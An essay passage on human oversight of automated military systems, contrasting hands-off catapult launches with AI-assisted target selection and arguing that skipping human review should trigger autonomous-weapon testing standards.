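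Sometimes a person overseeing a machine has no time to intervene, or makes things worse by intervening. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the best angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn argues that simply putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

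A catapult launch is a narrow task that the Navy repeats constantly under known conditions. Shooting down an incoming missile is somewhat similar, and the useful human decisions come beforehand, when someone chooses where and when to switch on the automatic mode and makes sure that friendly aircraft are not in the way. Deciding whether to bomb a lorry beside a farmhouse is a different kind of task. If the software saves an analyst six hours on each target, a 20-minute independent check still leaves most of that time saved.

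Some launchers will escape during those 20 minutes, and a commander may decide that the delay is unacceptable. Nobody would then be able to catch the system's errors, so he should hold it to the same testing standards and limits on area and time as an autonomous weapon, even if an operator still presses a button to approve each strike.
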